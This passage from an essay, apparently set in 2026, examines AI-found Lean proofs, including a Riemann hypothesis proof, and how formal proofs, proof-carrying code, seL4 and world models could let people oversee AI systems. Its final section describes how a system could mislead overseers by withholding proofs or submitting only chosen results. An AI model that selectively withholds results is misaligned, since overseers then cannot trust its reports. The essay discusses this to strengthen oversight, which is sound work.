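Other groups have tried to reconstruct the whole proof. A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform to turn the code into an article with a clearer logical structure, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Root.cz describes two more expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, which were prepared with much help from AI and which nobody has independently reviewed in full. In early December, the Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

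The Lean proof has also become far shorter. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8 percent, and their version never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a rewrite that is about 76,000 lines long and a more readable edition of about 300,000. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the division into files had hidden, and then reorganized the result. Some parts needed new arguments. The five theorems are identical to the originals, and all six kernels that Rubinstein's group ran accepted the compact edition.

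Sernau declined to say much more about the method. In most sciences that would be a reason to doubt the result, but here it wasn't, because anyone could run the checks. The lack of detail matters more to people trying to understand the proof. When Sernau released the rewrite, no mathematician had read it through, and there was no paper to go with it.

The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Nobody could calculate it for this theorem, because the formal proof came first. That proof then shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so the length of a first version is a poor guide to how much there is to understand.

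### Short proofs can be obscure too

Short proofs can be hard to understand too. AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 Olympiad inequality has only two main tactics, but the second just gives `nlinarith` some cubes as hints. A reader can tell that some combination of the hints proves the inequality, but not which combination, or how AlphaProof arrived at cubes. The proof term contains the combination, but it is hard to find among all the elementary arithmetic.

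AlphaProof also chooses names with no regard for a human reader, and a variable in one of its proofs may be called `and`. In that style, the small theorem from the first section could have this proof:

```
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun and => ⟨and.2, and.1⟩
```

Here `and` is a label for the assumption that P and Q are both true, which was labeled `h` in the earlier version. `and.1` and `and.2` are its first and second halves, and the angle brackets stand for `And.intro`. The kernel ignores such names, so it treats the two proofs as the same. A person may well read `and` as the logical operation and get lost. One line is easy to decode, but in a forty-step proof with a prime called `and` and an inequality called `S`, the reader has to remember what each name stands for.

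A simple program could rename the variables, but it couldn't explain, as a good mathematical paper does, which step contains the main idea, which steps are routine, and why anyone would expect the approach to work.

### What would vouch for an explanation?

If a prover has no language, a second system that does could explain its proofs. The Riemann case comes close to testing this, because people wrote most of the accounts with help from language models, often models other than the one that found the proof. Holtz used ChatGPT, while Rubinstein used Codex and Gemini as well as Claude. Within two weeks they had a usable outline of a 17-million-line proof.

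The conditions were favourable, though, because Claude had learned mathematics from people and its proof used objects that already had names. A prover that had started from axioms might use concepts that have no human name, and a language model would have to invent the vocabulary as well as the explanation. Even familiar material was hard to label. A classifier trained for the online map to predict each file's field of mathematics matched a language model's classification about half the time.

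A checked proof also leaves open whether the accompanying explanation is right. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper uses different arguments from the Lean version, which shows that an explanation and a proof can come to differ without anyone noticing.

Part of an explanation can become a theorem, however. Suppose an explainer claims that the Riemann proof first establishes the ceiling on prime sums and then derives the hypothesis from it. Someone can write the ceiling in Lean as an assumption and ask for a proof that the hypothesis follows. The illustrated guide to the code records this check, which two kernels accepted. The first half, with the ceiling as its conclusion, must also pass, because a false assumption would imply the hypothesis too. If both halves pass, the outline describes a valid route to the theorem, regardless of who wrote it.

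This works for the basic structure of an explanation, but remarks such as "the main idea is to imitate multiplicity" have no formal counterpart. An overseer could test some of them indirectly, for instance by removing a lemma that the explainer calls essential and checking whether the prover can still complete the proof. Others need an expert who understands the subject well enough to object. Alpöge's note includes a timeline of the discovery and warns that where Claude was the expert, the text paraphrases a machine-written summary that "might make zero sense".

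### Which claims about an AI's work can be theorems

An overseer of an AI system will usually care more about what the system has built or done than about prime numbers. A claim can be a theorem only if everything it mentions has an exact definition. Programs meet this condition because a programming language defines exactly what each instruction does.

Suppose an AI without language has written a program called `sort`, which puts lists of numbers in order. It could report its success like this:

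```
theorem sort_correct (l : List ℕ) :
  (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
```

The part before `∧` requires that no number in the output be larger than a later one. The part after it requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Both are necessary, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

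If `sort` works by inserting one number at a time into a list that is already in order, the proof is a short induction. An empty list is in order. To add x to an ordered list, the program places it just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Everything before x is then smaller than x and everything after it is at least as large, so the list is still in order, and it contains exactly x and the old numbers. Repeating this step covers every possible list, whereas a tester can only try some.

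A checked proof about `sort` is a better report on the program than a prose description from an AI. But it leaves out how long `sort` takes, which might be a year for a list of fifty numbers. An overseer who cares about speed could define what counts as a step and ask for a theorem about the number of steps.

The claim "The AI did not copy any customer data while writing the program" concerns events on particular computers on a particular day, and no definition in Lean refers to those events. An engineer could enter the day's activity log into Lean as a list and prove that no entry records a copy. But the theorem would be about the list, and whether the list is complete depends on the software that kept the log.

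Overseers can learn more about an AI's conduct from proofs if people prove limits on that conduct beforehand. The operating-system core seL4, for which researchers completed the first correctness proof in 2009, has proofs that a program confined to one part of the system can't read or change data in another without permission. These proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe, and they don't cover leaks through timing. An overseer who ran an AI inside such a system would have good grounds for saying what the AI could not have done. The proofs would not show what it did inside its own part of the system, or what its aims were. Nobody has a definition of a neural network's goals that would let anyone state "it wants what we want" as a theorem, let alone prove it.

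### Programs that arrive with proofs

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) set out a way to accept software from an untrusted source because a proof comes with it. The computer that will run the program publishes its safety rules, for example that the program may read only the memory that holds the current network message. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it follows these rules. The receiving computer works out from the program's instructions what must be true for the program to follow the rules, then checks that the proof establishes this.

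The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered version still obeys the rules and is safe to run. Necula and Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. The filters ran faster than those that relied on constant safety checks, because the receiver checked the proof only once, before running them.

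An AI with no language could be the supplier under this scheme, since both the rules and the proof are formal. But the rules exclude only certain kinds of harm. A filter that obeys all of them may still select the wrong traffic, unless the receiver has also specified which traffic to select.

For a long time the main obstacle to formal proofs was the labour they required. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for under 10,000 lines of C. AI has greatly reduced that labour. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave general language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a highly automated checker, 44 percent in a verified form of Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Adding a description of the task in ordinary language made no significant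 difference. That is mildly encouraging for systems that would report their work only through proofs, although these models had all learned from human text and could presumably infer what a specification was for.

Verified code is also in serious use. According to the news page of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, Microsoft Research reported in July 2026 on verifying production algorithms in its cryptographic library, SymCrypt. A tool called Aeneas translates the library's Rust code into Lean, where people can prove that it computes the right function. Even with such a proof, an attacker may be able to learn a secret key from how long the computation takes, so Microsoft's 2025 plan for the project included a separate tool that searches the compiled code for such leaks.

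Two older studies show where verified software tends to fail. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), fed randomly generated programs to several compilers. They found errors in the central stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose central stages have a formal proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), found 16 bugs in three systems with proofs. The bugs arose because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the surrounding software, the specification or the verification tools. Proofs seem to work very well for the parts they cover, so an overseer should focus on the assumptions they rely on.

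### When the theorem is about a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend this approach from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world it affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or at least a checkable bound on the risk that it doesn't.

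A water tank is about the simplest case. The tank holds 100 litres, and the specification is that it never overflows. Each minute, a controller reads the gauge and opens the inlet for that minute if the reading is 90 litres or less. The model consists of three assumptions: an open inlet adds at most 5 litres a minute, a closed inlet adds nothing, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 3 litres.

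Suppose the tank starts with at most 100 litres. When the inlet opens, the true level is at most 93, so a minute later it is at most 98. At all other times the level doesn't rise. The tank therefore never overflows, and Lean could easily check this argument.

If the inlet sticks open, the tank will overflow and the theorem will still be true. Andrew Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is essentially that a proof gives certainty about symbols, while its conclusions about the world are only as good as the model. He argues that the dangers people most want to exclude involve things like human bodies and whole societies, which nobody can model closely enough, and that even a good model would need measurements nobody can make. With a physical device, unlike a program, the recipient also has to inspect the device to know that the certificate applies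 to it.

Supporters of the approach can reply that a model doesn't have to be accurate as long as it is cautious. The engineers could allow for an inlet that takes an extra minute to close. Under that model, the old controller fails, since the level could reach 93 + 5 + 5 = 103. If the controller opens the inlet only at readings of 85 or below, the highest possible level is 88 + 5 + 5 = 98, and the proof works again. The engineers can also add a separate device that detects anything the model rules out, such as a level that rises while the inlet is supposed to be shut, and cuts off the supply. And because the model was written down, critics could at least have questioned its assumption about sticking valves before the tank was built.

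These replies are convincing for tanks, and probably for much ordinary engineering, where people know roughly how parts fail. They are much less convincing for a specification such as "does not harm people". Nobody knows how to write that down, and a model cautious enough to cover every way of harming people might rule out every action the AI could take. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build the models. But if the AI has no language, people would have to read and judge a very large formal description of the world written by a machine. This is the hardest case for premise 4, that the formal statement matches what people wanted to know.

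### What no proof reports

A kernel checks only the file it receives. If a system has proved ten theorems and submits three, the three proofs look the same as they would if it had proved nothing else. A set of true results could therefore mislead an overseer. For example, a system asked about the safety of four control programs might return proofs for only three. If the overseer chose the questions, they can at least see that a proof is missing, but they can't tell whether the program is unsafe, the proof was too hard, or the system had a proof and withheld it.

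People also withhold results for a time. Alpöge had the Riemann proof late on November 15 and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether it could be announced, because the company was about to go public, according to the Associated Press report that Mint cites. The announcement came five days later. The 17 million lines of Lean contain none of this history, which comes from the note and the press.

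A proof also doesn't record why the system worked on one theorem and not another. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but Claude made progress on a related question, raising the proven lower bound on the proportion of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Claude wrote both a paper and a formal proof. Someone who had only the formal proof would have learned the new percentage, and might reasonably have assumed that Claude had been asked to improve it.

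A checked proof also leaves out the rest of the system's activity. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, people argued about whether the company had used work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were pursuing the same problem. OpenAI said it had started after hearing a rumour. It also made a statement, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, about when its researchers and agents had first seen any of the pair's work. Lean would accept the proof whether or not that statement was true. Nor does the proof show how much computation went into finding it. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens the model produced would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra.

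For language models, people fill some of these gaps by reading what the model wrote while it worked. Anthropic reconstructed the history of the Fermat project from Claude's reasoning and written updates. A system without language would leave no such text, but it could leave a record like the project's shared graph, where Claude posted each intermediate theorem as a "card" and attached a proof once the proof-checking software had accepted it. An overseer could require a prover to register every statement before attempting it, so that the record also included failures and abandoned work. This record would be entirely formal, and it would be worth trusting if the prover could not control the software that kept it.

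How much such a record would reveal depends on how the prover works. AlphaProof has to send every tactic to Lean, so a log of its requests would cover nearly the whole search. The kind of system that Silver, Sutton and LeCun expect might do almost all of its reasoning in continuous vectors and call Lean only once, to check a finished proof.
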